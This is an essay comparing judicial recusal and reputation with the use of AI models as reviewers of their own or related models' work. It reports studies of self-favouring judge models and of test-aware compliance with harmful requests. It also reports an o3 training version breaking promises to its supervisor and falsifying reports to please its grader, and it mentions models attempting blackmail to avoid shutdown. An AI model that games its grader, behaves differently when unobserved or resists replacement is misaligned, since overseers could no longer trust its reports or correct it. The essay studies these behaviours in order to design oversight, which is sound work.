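State judges have their own recusal rules, but the Constitution sets a minimum standard that they must all meet. The Supreme Court applied that standard in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). A West Virginia jury had awarded Hugh Caperton, a mine owner, $50 million against the coal company Massey. While the appeal was pending, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent money to help a lawyer, Brent Benjamin, win a seat on the court that would hear it. FIRE's *Caperton v. Massey* puts the sum at about $3 million.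 According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co*, that was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent combined, and over three times what his own campaign spent.

Benjamin won, refused to recuse himself, and voted with the 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict. The court then agreed to rehear the case, and two of his colleagues recused themselves. Benjamin was by then acting chief justice, and CCBJ's *Supreme Court Watch Caperton v. Massey Coal Co. Inc* reports that he chose their replacements. The court again ruled for Massey, 3–2.

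The US Supreme Court held 5–4 that Benjamin should have stepped aside because, on "these extreme facts", the probability of bias was too high for a fair hearing. It did not have to find that he was actually biased. Benjamin had written that he had no "direct, personal, substantial, pecuniary interest" in the case, which was true in the narrow sense that neither outcome would have paid him anything. He may have been sincere. But people are not good at noticing how much their gratitude influences them, and the Court's test works whether or not the judge notices.

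### Judges who rule on their own recusal

A request for recusal normally goes to the judge it concerns. She has to decide whether a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality, a question she is poorly placed to answer.

In *Essays on Courts, Randomization, and Experiments*, a Columbia University dissertation, Thorley (2019) reports what he describes as the first randomised field experiment on judges in active cases. He and his collaborators found civil cases in Wisconsin and Texas in which one of the lawyers had donated to the judge's election campaign. They randomly chose some of the judges to receive a letter from a non-governmental organisation pointing out the possible conflict and asking for recusal. The results supported sceptics of self-recusal and cast doubt on the usual remedy of disclosure, in which the judge tells both sides about the conflict and leaves it to them to object.

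Thorley thinks neither result is surprising. A judge who steps aside has to admit a conflict, wastes what she knows about the case, and may appear to be avoiding work. A lawyer who asks a judge to step aside has to keep appearing before her if she refuses. Thorley quotes a saying among Texas lawyers that anyone who points a recusal motion at a judge should "make sure it is loaded with a silver bullet". Disclosure may therefore give a lawyer information that he is afraid to use.

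The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that more than 130 federal judges had heard cases involving companies in which they or their families held shares. Such conflicts should be easy to spot, because a judge only has to compare her investments with the names of the parties. But she can honestly miss one, for instance if a broker bought the shares for her. Court software could catch the conflict before the court assigns her the case.

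Friendships are harder to judge because section 455 does not list them. Lazarus (2026), in *Lessons from the States for Promoting Procedural Regularity*, describes two recent examples from the Supreme Court. In December 2024 Justice Gorsuch withdrew from a major environmental case a few days before the argument. Lazarus suspects that he did so because of a close acquaintance who had given him valuable gifts and allegedly had a financial interest in the case. Weeks later Justice Barrett recused herself from a case about a religious charter school, perhaps because of her friendship with a law professor who had helped to represent the school. The other justices split evenly, which left the lower court's ruling in place, so her absence may well have decided the outcome.

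Lazarus counts these among the better examples, because both justices stepped aside. But neither explained why, so other judges with influential friends learned nothing about when to do the same.

The justices often say they have a "duty to sit", because nobody can replace a missing member of the Supreme Court. In 2023 they adopted their first written ethics code, which explains when a justice should recuse herself but sets out no procedure for applying it. They reportedly could not agree on a procedure. Three wanted guidance from other federal judges, and at least two thought any oversight would threaten their independence. Lazarus regards disciplinary sanctions and peer review as "non-starters" for the justices, and proposes milder changes to procedure.

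Lazarus also discloses a conflict of his own. He is an old friend and former roommate of Chief Justice Roberts, and whenever he argued a case before the Court he told the other lawyers so in writing. None of them asked Roberts to withdraw. Lazarus thinks they were right, and perhaps they were, but Thorley's account suggests that they kept quiet because few lawyers would want to begin an argument by telling the Chief Justice that he should withdraw.

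### What an AI system could have an interest in

An AI system can be in positions that would disqualify a person, even without financial holdings or personal ties. An operator may have a model check its own decisions. A hospital choosing a chatbot may ask a model to compare several, including one from the model's own developer. A company may even use a model to score the models that might replace it.

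People disagree about whether a model wants anything in these situations, but section 455's general test suggests that an operator only has to ask whether an outsider would have reason to doubt the result. The simulations in which models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown are reason enough to keep a model out of decisions about its own replacement, even if nobody can explain the behaviour.

Researchers know much more about how models judge their own output and that of other models from the same developer (their "model family"). They can count how often a judge model favours either, but the counts are hard to interpret because a good model ought to rate its own answers highly.

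### Removing quality from the comparison

A model that ranks its own answer first may be favouring itself, or its answer may be the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated these possibilities by comparing how different models ranked the same answer. They gave 620 questions from practising American doctors to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers to it, with the models' names hidden and the order shuffled.

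For each answer, the researchers calculated

D = r_outside − r_own

Here r_own is the rank an answer's author gave it, and r_outside is the average rank the other seven judges gave it. A positive D means the author ranked the answer more favourably than the others did. If the author ranked it second and the others ranked it fourth on average, D is 2. Every judge ranks a strong answer highly, so the answer's quality largely cancels out in the difference.

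All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The table gives four of them.

| Judge | Places by which it favoured its own answers | Share of competing answers it ranked below its own | Average place of its answers with all eight judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% | 4.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% | 1.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% | 6.52 |
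| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% | 6.99 |

Claude Opus 5 picked its own answers as winners more often than any other judge did, but the other judges also rated those answers well. Both Qwen models usually ranked their own answers low, but not as low as the other judges did. Counting only wins would therefore make Opus look like the most biased judge and make both Qwen models look unbiased.

Hiding who wrote each answer did not reduce the judges' bias. When Ansari and colleagues repeated the rankings for 200 of the questions with the author's name on every answer, the average bias was 1.15 places, compared with 1.24 when the names were hidden. The judges were presumably responding to something in the answers, such as their style or the kind of evidence they used. Removing the scoring criteria made no clear difference to the bias either.

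Like Thorley's letter, putting names on the answers informed each judge that it had a conflict, but the judges kept ranking much as before.

A positive D does not prove that a judge is wrong. A model that rates a drug as safe will recommend it in an answer and approve of the recommendation when it reviews the answer later. If the other seven models are mistaken about the drug, the higher ranking is justified. Doctors have not yet finished a blind review of the answers, so nobody knows how often this happened. But for an operator who wants a check on a model's decisions, a model that approves its own mistake because it repeats the same error is no better as a reviewer than one that approves it because it favors its own answers.

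Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with quality more directly, by asking people. Three trained raters scored each of 5,364 answers by nine models, and the same models then scored the answers as judges. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation to each judge's scores:

judge's score = a + b × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if the answer is from its family)

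The terms *a* and *b* allow for judges that are generally harsh or generous, or that follow human opinion only loosely. The remaining terms are γ, the bonus for the judge's own answers, and λ, the bonus for answers by related models. In the researchers' illustration, *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate an answer at 0.5, the judge gives it 0.40 when an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 when the judge wrote it.

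GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave inflated scores to their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also did so for other models in their families. The Llama and Mistral judges did not favour their own families, and the smallest Llama model scored its own answers more harshly than those of other models. Most of the effects were small, but the leading models' scores were so close that a bias of this size could change which ranked first.

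*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models favour their own answers by comparing their verdicts with the combined verdict of three other models. The three models gave Qwen2.5-72B 54.5 per cent of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B, while Qwen gave itself 52.3 per cent. Llama gave Qwen only 50 per cent, so comparing just Qwen's and Llama's verdicts would have misleadingly suggested that Qwen favoured itself.

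Chen and colleagues found much more self-preference in small models than in large ones. The smallest Qwen model rated its own answers 41.7 percentage points above the outside verdict, compared with 2.1 points for a model 28 times its size. But greater capability evidently does not eliminate the bias, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which is far stronger than any of these models, was the most biased judge in the medical study.

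Disguising the answers' style helped more than hiding names. When a third model rewrote both sides' answers in the same style, the excess for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. An operator could do the same, but the rewriting might introduce errors, and some of the bias would remain.

### Favouring relatives

An operator might have one Claude or GPT model review another from the same family and regard that as a second opinion. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this assumption using the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. No model judged its own answers, so any favouritism had to be towards other models in its family.

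The researchers first compared how each judge model rated answers from its own family with how it rated the other families' answers. Qwen appeared to favour its own family by 16 percentage points, and Yi appeared impartial. But the Qwen answers were the best of the four and the Yi answers the worst, so this comparison mostly measured quality. The researchers then compared each judge's ratings of its own family's answers with the other three judges' ratings of the same answers. All four judges favoured their own family's answers, by amounts ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. This bias did not shrink when the researchers allowed for human opinions of the answers.

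Familiarity may be part of the cause. A language model can calculate how predictable a text is to it, and these judges assigned each word, or part of a word, about twice the probability when a related model had written it. Allowing for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61 per cent. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity produces the bias, because it could also accompany qualities that the judge is right to value. If familiarity is the cause, however, hiding names could not have worked, because the judge would be reacting to the wording.

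Some tests find little or no favouritism. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Judges from the same family as the model that wrote an answer rated it about the same as other judges did, and the largest gap was only 0.035 standard deviations. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, also found no strong pattern of judges favouring models from their own family. Family preference therefore seems to vary with the task and the models, so an operator would do better to measure it than to assume a figure from another study.

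Still, the health study gives little reason to rely on model judges. They were impartial between model families but poor at recognising what people thought was a good answer. The correlation between their scores and people's scores was only about 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with about 0.18 between the judges themselves.

### Different families, same mistakes

Replacing a judge who has a conflict of interest helps only if the replacement does not share it. If a judge owns shares in a bank that is party to a case, the court can assign a judge who owns none. But a replacement AI model, even one from another company, could share the old model's problem if both learned from much the same text.

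Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. When Kim and colleagues used some of the models as judges, each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was greater for models from the judge's own developer, but the more accurate models shared many errors even across companies.

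Current models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Across a larger set of leading models, those from different companies shared errors about as much as those from the same company. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, with a correlation of 0.07.

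A short calculation gives a sense of what this means for review. If the first model errs with probability *p*, the reviewer errs with probability *q*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the probability that both are wrong is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 wrong. A reviewer catches a mistake if it reaches the right answer itself. The table uses the accuracies and correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured, except in the top row, which is hypothetical.

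| Reviewer | Wrong decisions caught, out of 80 | Right decisions disputed, out of 920 |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the first model, with unrelated errors | 74 | 74 |
| Leading model from another company (92% accurate, correlation 0.56) | 32 | 32 |
| Small open model (66% accurate, correlation 0.07) | 44 | 304 |

The leading model misses 48 mistakes, while an equally accurate reviewer with unrelated errors would miss six. The small model catches more of them, but it also disputes almost a third of the correct decisions, which would be disastrous if it could overrule them. It might be useful for choosing cases for a person to review. These numbers come from one kind of test, and the correlation between errors could be higher or lower for benefit claims.

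Adding more reviewers helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put nine models from seven families on a panel and had them classify how pairs of sentences were related. He estimated the number of independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time, and the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel on each of three sets of questions. Kohli measured correctness by the majority opinion of 100 people per question, and many of the questions were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may have been defensible readings, though judges who misread a question in the same way still don't provide independent opinions.

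In Hossain and colleagues' tests, mixing strong and weak models made a panel more independent, but the mixed panel was not the most accurate. Its eleven models counted as 3.8 independent votes, and their majority verdict was right 91.5 per cent of the time. A panel of GPT, Claude and Grok counted as only 1.4 independent votes but was right 93.3 per cent of the time.

### Assigning the reviewer

The simplest way to recuse a model is never to send it the case. The operator's software records which model made each decision, so it can exclude that model and related models from reviewing that decision. This works equally well whether or not the model recognises its bias, cares about being fair, or has any interests at all.

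Self-recusal takes something like a conscience, because Benjamin would have had to notice his gratitude to Blankenship and then give up the case because of it. An operator who asks a model whether it can judge its own answer fairly is likewise relying on it to notice its bias and step aside. Models are unreliable even at reporting which information changed their answers, and in the medical study, a model that knew which answer was its own still favoured it.

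Excluding related models is only a start, because company names are an imperfect guide to which models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no published connection between the two. A developer may also build its product on another company's model without disclosing it. Testing candidate reviewers on cases with trusted answers is safer, because it shows which of them repeat the first model's mistakes.

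Such a test should cover the errors the operator is worried about. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) had models check one another's answers for several kinds of bias, such as deferring to an authority or to the user's stated preference. A checker from the same family as the model it checked undid only a fraction of the bias's effect, but which checker from another family worked best depended on the bias.

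When the hospital compares chatbots, the model reviewing them has to come from a company that makes none of the candidates. If every suitable company makes one, people should do the review. People should also make any decision about replacing a model, at least until someone has studied how models behave when they make that decision.

Supreme Court justices have a duty to sit because nobody can take an absent justice's place, whereas an operator can usually bring in another model within minutes. It is harder to find a reviewer that is accurate and makes different mistakes from the first model, and for some decisions that reviewer will still have to be a person.

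Someone also has to choose the replacement, and Benjamin's case shows the danger of letting someone with a conflict do it. He picked two of the judges who reheard Caperton's case while his own impartiality was in question. An AI agent that can select its own reviewer could settle on whichever one approves most of its work, even if nobody intended that. An insurer that saves money on every refusal could do the same. It would be better to fix the list of eligible reviewers in advance, have software pick from it at random, and let someone outside the company see which reviewer handled each case.

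## Reputation and the effect of being watched

When people can see who decided each case, they form opinions of the decision makers. Suppose the lawyers at a benefits tribunal all know that one judge is good on trusts. The tribunal's president can send her the trust cases. She may also take more care over them, because she likes being known for getting them right.

When the court president sends a judge cases because of her reputation, the president is using it as information. This is selection, and it would work even if she didn't know what anyone thought of her. Her reputation can also motivate her to take more care. That is close to deterrence, since she changes her decisions because of what they will do for her, although she may be hoping for praise rather than fearing a loss. An AI system can have a track record as easily as a judge can, but it is harder to say whether anything in it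 responds to other people's opinions.

### What judges want

Life tenure and a fixed salary remove most of the incentives that economists usually study. Richard Posner, a federal appeal judge, argued in *What Do Judges and Justices Maximize? (The Same Thing Everybody Else Does)* (1993) that judges still respond to incentives. He thought that they want leisure, prestige and power as well as the chance to put their own views into law. He compared them to voters and to spectators at a play, who readily take sides although they have nothing to gain. Other economists had been working towards this view since the early 1970s, according to *Justice Without Romance* (2020).

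A blog post from LSE (2013) supports Posner's view, citing the Supreme Court's shrinking caseload. Justices who cared only about policy should want to hear more cases to influence more of the law, but the Court hears fewer than it did in the 1970s.

Posner's list does not specify whose good opinion a judge wants. Baum (2008) argues in *Judges and their audiences* that judges seek the approval of groups that matter to them, such as colleagues, other lawyers, friends, political allies and journalists. Graber (2007), reviewing the book, agreed that earlier theories had neglected judges' ordinary wish to be liked and to think well of themselves. On Baum's account, two equally ambitious judges may decide the same case differently because one hopes to impress law professors and the other a political movement.

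Carrington and Cramton (2009), in *Original Sin and Judicial Independence*, regard the moral judgment of the legal profession as a primary check on judges, which lawyers exercise through public hearings and published opinions. If lawyers never criticise a bad judge, she loses a sense of accountability that might have restrained her. But lawyers are tempted to admire whichever judges agree with them, or to defend all judges uncritically. Carrington and Cramton therefore also want formal procedures for punishing misconduct, partly to remind lawyers of their duty.

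Carrington and Cramton give an example of how hard it is to tell conscience from a wish for applause. Thomas Cooley, a newly elected Republican judge in Michigan, held in 1865 that the state constitution did not let Union soldiers vote by mail. The ruling deprived several fellow Republicans of offices they thought they had won, and people of all parties admired him for it. Carrington and Cramton ask whether he might have sacrificed his friends' jobs to win that admiration. Nobody can know, and it may not matter to litigants as long as the judge's audience admires the right things.

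### Publishing for an audience

Federal trial judges can choose which of their opinions to publish, so they partly control what others know about their work. Choi, Gulati and Eric Posner (2012) used this choice to study judges' motives in *What Do Federal District Judges Want?* In data from 2001 and 2002, trial judges seemed to keep their workload down while protecting their reputation and chances of promotion.

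When a circuit's appeal judges were politically alike, trial judges could better predict which decisions the appeal judges would affirm. These trial judges published more opinions and were affirmed more often. When the appeal judges were politically mixed, trial judges published fewer opinions, but of higher quality. We would expect this of judges who care about their record, though judges who merely dislike having cases sent back might do much the same.

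Other evidence gives less support to the idea that judges publish to get promoted. *Decision Making* describes Taha's 2001 study of 188 decisions, which found that busier judges published less but found no sign that judges published to advertise themselves for a higher court. The sample is small, and judges may want a reputation for its own sake. Gugliuzza and Anderson (2025) examine trial judges who seek out particular kinds of cases, and one motive they list is the "fame and adulation" of being known as the expert. They think the practice damages public trust in the courts.

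### Why an ambitious judge contradicts too much

Wanting to look able can make a judge decide worse. *Careerist judges and the appeals process* (Levy, 2005) shows how, using a model of a judge who cares only about looking able. Each case has a right answer, yes or no. Earlier decisions in similar cases point to yes, and they are right with probability *q*. The judge also forms her own reading of the case, which is right with probability *t*. This probability is her ability, which only she knows, and it lies between 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) and 1.

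If her reading agrees with the earlier decisions, she rules yes. If it points to no, the chance that the earlier decisions are nevertheless right is, by Bayes' rule,

(1 − t)q / [(1 − t)q + t(1 − q)]

If *q* is 0.8 and *t* is 0.7, the chance is 0.24/0.38, or 63 per cent, so she should follow the earlier decisions. If nobody could appeal, a judge who cared only about the right answer would contradict them only if her ability was above 0.8.

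An ambitious judge also has to consider the person she wants to impress, such as a member of a promotions committee. He sees her decision and the result of any appeal, but not her ability or her private reading. He knows that weak judges have little reason to depart from earlier decisions, so he takes a departure as a sign of ability. This gives more judges a reason to depart.

Levy's equations imply that when *q* is 0.8, every judge with an ability above about 0.57 ends up contradicting the earlier decisions whenever her own reading disagrees with them. The table gives the ability the committee member would then attribute to a judge if he knew whether she was right.

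| | She was right | She was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She contradicted earlier decisions | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| She followed them | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Contradicting earns her more credit if she is right and hurts her reputation less if she is wrong. The judge with an ability of 0.7 therefore rules no, even though she knows she is probably wrong.

Appeal keeps the weakest judges from copying her. In this example, losing parties appeal 52 per cent of the decisions that contradict earlier ones but only 9 per cent of those that follow them, and in Levy's model the higher court always finds the right answer. A judge whose own reading is worthless would be wrong four times out of five if she contradicted the earlier decisions, and the higher court would often expose her, so she does better to follow them.

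The threshold never rises above 0.625, however reliable the earlier decisions are. If they were right 99 per cent of the time, a judge with an ability of 0.7 would still contradict them whenever she read the case differently, even though she would have only about a 2 per cent chance of being right when she did.

Levy finds that judges make worse decisions when the committee that promotes them is better informed. Senior judges can often tell who was right without waiting for an appeal, so following earlier decisions doesn't hide a weak judge's lack of ability, and she has less reason to follow them. Following them is safer for her when the committee is made up of lay people, who learn only from appeals. However, Levy compares only the quality of the decisions, and senior judges may be better at choosing whom to promote.

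Real judges usually care about the right answer too, and Levy notes that such judges would fall between her two extremes. The model also fits American federal courts poorly, because a president's party affects promotion far more than reversals do. But it fits any system that rewards people for seeming clever when nobody can easily check whether they were right.

### Expecting to explain yourself

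Levy's judge calculates exactly how she will look. Psychologists have studied the less deliberate ways people's thinking changes when they expect to have to justify themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically.

Accountability helps most if people learn, before they have made up their minds, that they will have to answer to someone whose views they do not know. That person should also care about accuracy, be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and want to know how people reached their judgment, not only how it turned out.

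When people know what their audience thinks, they often adopt its view, which saves them the trouble of thinking. If they learn only after committing to an answer that they must justify it, they tend to become defensive and look for reasons why they were right. Accountability can even worsen some errors. For instance, people who have to justify a prediction may give more weight to irrelevant details.

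A trial judge who does not yet know which appeal judges will review her is close to the ideal position. If all the appeal judges in her circuit think alike, she can tailor her decisions to their views. This may partly explain why like-minded appeal judges affirmed more decisions in Choi and colleagues' data.

### A job offer in an audit

An AI model's decisions can also shift when somebody objects to them. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) had nine current models assist a fictional senior associate at an audit firm. In one case, a manufacturer had set aside $850,000 to cover unpaid customer bills, while the auditors estimated that it needed $1.95 million. Management's documents backed only one of its two explanations for the difference, so the evidence supported a figure of $1.4 million.

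After a model gave its estimate, the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of Lee's or the client's chief financial officer told Lee in a message that the estimate was too high or too low, but offered no new evidence. Wang analysed the 371 runs in which the model's first estimate matched the evidence.

Only two of the 371 estimates fell when the client's finance chief called them too high. The auditors had more influence. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic raised their estimates in 25 per cent of runs when the partner called them too low, compared with 4 per cent when the message only asked for confirmation. Two smaller open models followed the partner almost every time, even when he pushed them towards the client's figure. This resembles the conformity that Lerner and Tetlock describe, since the models gave more weight to a superior's opinion although he offered no evidence.

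In some messages, the partner or the finance chief added a career inducement. The finance chief said that the client would be hiring an associate controller and that Lee would have a good chance "if this audit goes well". For comparison, other messages contained an irrelevant sentence, such as one about an office move. The models yielded in 52 of 1,484 runs with the inducement and in 194 of 1,484 with the irrelevant sentence. When the client hinted at a job, the models referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 runs, compared with 40 of 742 comparison runs.

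The inducement was for Lee, not the model, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would respond to a reward of its own. The result is still surprising, because a model that put Lee's interests first, or imitated an auditor who wanted the job, should have yielded more often. In most of the studies of human auditors that Wang cites, career and financial incentives pushed the auditors towards the client's position.

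The models may have learned the profession's rules. The accountants' code of ethics clearly treats a client's job offer as a threat to independence, and eight of the nine models escalated it much more often than the irrelevant message. The code leaves more to judgment when a superior hints at promotion, and the models differed in how they handled that case. The three GPT-6 models escalated the hint 72 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. The pattern fits this explanation, but Wang does not claim to know why the models behaved this way.

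### Telling a model that someone is watching

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, tested the effect of observation more directly. They ran 100 debates among four copies of GPT-5.2 on whether AI is conscious, changing only what the instructions said about who was watching. They measured how varied the vocabulary was by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words.

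This measure rose by about 24 to 25 per cent over a debate when the instructions said that people were monitoring and evaluating it. It rose by 22 per cent when the instructions said an automated system was doing so, and by 18 per cent when researchers were only an audience. The paper concludes that human evaluators have a stronger effect than automated ones, but this conclusion rests on a gap of two or three points between groups of 20 debates. The experiment measured only style, so it cannot show that a watched model makes better decisions.

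Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, studied behaviour that matters more, whether models carry out harmful requests. They found the internal activity that accompanied reasoning about a possible test and edited three open models to strengthen or weaken it, without telling the models anything about being watched. In one model, QwQ-32B, 18 per cent of responses normally showed awareness of a test. The editing could raise that share to 58 per cent or reduce it to below 1 per cent.

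Greater test awareness did not consistently make models more likely to refuse harmful requests. When the targets were obviously fictional, it made the models more likely to comply, perhaps because nobody would be hurt. When the targets looked real, less awareness doubled the number of harmful tasks that another model, Qwen3-32B, carried out, but the other models did not all follow that pattern.

Results like these have at least three possible explanations, none of which requires a model to care about its reputation. The simplest is that models imitate the human writing they learn from, and people write more carefully for an evaluator. Instructions that mention university researchers might prompt a richer vocabulary, just as a mention of ships might prompt nautical terms.

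Training could also produce the behaviour directly, since a model rewarded for reporting suspicious offers may report the client's job offer whether or not anyone is watching. Finally, a model may recognise a test and give the answer it predicts will score well. A career hint at the end of a message about bad debts looks like something a researcher would write. The warnings about punishment in the simulated town may also have led models to recognise a test.

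Researchers can separate these explanations by changing what a model has learned about its evaluator's preferences. A fixed habit should persist after the change, and so should a general tendency to sound formal under observation. A model that aims for the evaluator's approval should change its behaviour to match the new preferences.

### Playing to the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually an automated program, scores a model's outputs and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned to do what its users and developers wanted or only what the grader rewarded, since the two normally look the same.

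One model decided to side with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice. The researchers could not just put the grader's preference in a prompt, because models sometimes recognise that as a trick, so they made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the opposite.

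Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed to finish the work. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in which the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Across 14 coding tests, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did. When the grader was not one of the two parties, the model's preferences changed much less.

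Imitation or a fixed habit would not easily explain this, because the late version's honesty depended heavily on what the grader supposedly rewarded. But the evidence comes from one training run of one model, which had not had the safety training a released model would receive. The researchers also had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably.

The late version resembles a judge who plays to an audience. Such a judge is hard to detect because she looks honest when the audience admires honesty, but she becomes unreliable when it wants something else or stops watching. Similarly, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one when its documents said that the grader rewarded honesty. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), warns that such a model may also score well on safety tests, so a good score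 would not show how it will behave when nobody is grading.

A judge usually has several audiences that want different things. An opinion that pleases a political movement may embarrass her in front of other judges, and tenure lets her disappoint all of them. A model trained by reinforcement learning has a much less varied audience, because training pushes it towards whatever the graders score highly. But developers can give two copies of a model different ideas about what the graders admire and compare what the copies do, which nobody could have done with Thomas Cooley and his voters. Højmark and colleagues want developers to run this test throughout training.

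### What a track record needs

A track record can be useful even if the decision maker has no interest in it. In *Who Would Win a Tournament of Judges*, Choi and Gulati (2003) complained that politicians call every judicial candidate the most deserving and then argue only about how the candidate is likely to vote. In *Choosing the Next Supreme Court Justice* (2004), they ranked appeal judges by productivity, quality of opinions and independence. Judges appointed by Donald Trump did best in a later ranking, which Gulati told Lat was "not what we expected" (*Trump Judges Are High-Performing ‘Mavericks,’ New Study Claims*).

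That ranking measured influence partly by how often courts elsewhere cited a judge. Citations are easy to count, but a court may cite an opinion because it is famous rather than because it is right. A ranking of AI systems would have the same weakness if it measured speed or user satisfaction instead of correct decisions.

The record also has to belong to a decision maker that stays the same. A judge is the same person from year to year, but a claims system may keep its name after its supplier replaces the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that would tie every AI agent to a legally responsible person or company. This would help a claimant find out whom to sue, but an agent's behaviour could still change while its owner stayed the same. To be useful for predicting decisions, the record would have to identify the exact model, instructions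 and tools, and begin a new entry when any of them changed.

Rebuilding a record takes time. A system that wrongly decided 1 per cent of trust claims would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting 300 in a row right, so an operator would need roughly 300 correct decisions in a row to be fairly confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent. If one claim in a hundred involves a trust, the operator would have to wait for about 30,000 claims, and the supplier may update the model before then.

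An operator can shorten the wait by running each new version on old claims whose correct outcomes are known. But the model may have seen published cases in training, or may treat an old claim as a test, so the record should also include random audits of its real decisions. Although trial judges can choose which of their opinions to publish, the supplier should not choose which results to publish.

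Finally, someone has to use the record when assigning work. Courts often assign cases at random instead, so that nobody can pick a favourable judge. An agency can send trust claims to the system that handles them best, but it could also choose the system that refuses the most claims. The rule for assigning work therefore has to reward correct decisions rather than ones that save money, and someone outside the agency should be able to check the rule.

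The agency will be tempted to use the record as a grader in training too, rewarding the next version for whatever raises its score. A model like the late version of o3 might then earn an excellent record on the decisions auditors check and behave differently on the rest.

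## Selection, training and professional norms

No court hears appeals from the US Supreme Court. Its justices rule on their own recusal, often leave emergency orders unexplained, and hold office for life with no higher court to be promoted to. They rely mostly on what they brought to the job, such as their legal education, habits and idea of how a judge should behave. Judges on the federal courts of appeals are in nearly the same position, because the Supreme Court reviews fewer than one per cent of their decisions. When outside checks are this weak, a great deal depends on who is selected and what they have learned.

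### Choosing good judges or punishing bad ones

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two reasons voters may have for removing a politician. They may want to punish her so that her successors behave better, or they may want someone better for the next term. These aims can conflict. Suppose a mayor has wasted public money but is still clearly more able than her opponent. Voters who want to deter waste should remove her, but the money is already gone by election day, and they are better off keeping her. Fearon showed that once voters believe candidates differ in quality, they tend to vote for the better one, which weakens the election as a deterrent.

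Jane Mansbridge argued in *A "Selection Model" of Political Representation* (2009) that selection can also save effort, because a person already keen to do a job well needs less watching or threatening afterwards. The better the chance of finding such a person, the more effort should go into the choice and the less into monitoring. In this model, the person chosen still has to explain and discuss her decisions, roughly as judges already do.

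Life tenure makes the choice of judge matter more. Suppose a good tribunal judge gets 5 per cent of claims wrong and a poor one 15 per cent, and each decides 300 claims a year for 20 years. The poor judge then makes 600 more wrong decisions than the good one. If half the candidates are poor, choosing at random leads to an average of 300 extra wrong decisions per appointment, while vetting that finds a good judge 80 per cent of the time leads to 120. If a poor judge could be dismissed after one year, a bad appointment would lead to only 30, but the US Senate almost never removes a federal judge.

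Selection has weaknesses too. A candidate for a permanent post has a strong reason to seem fair-minded until she is appointed, and less reason afterwards. The people choosing may also want something other than good judging, as American presidents often do when they promote judges from their own party.

### Two weeks of economics

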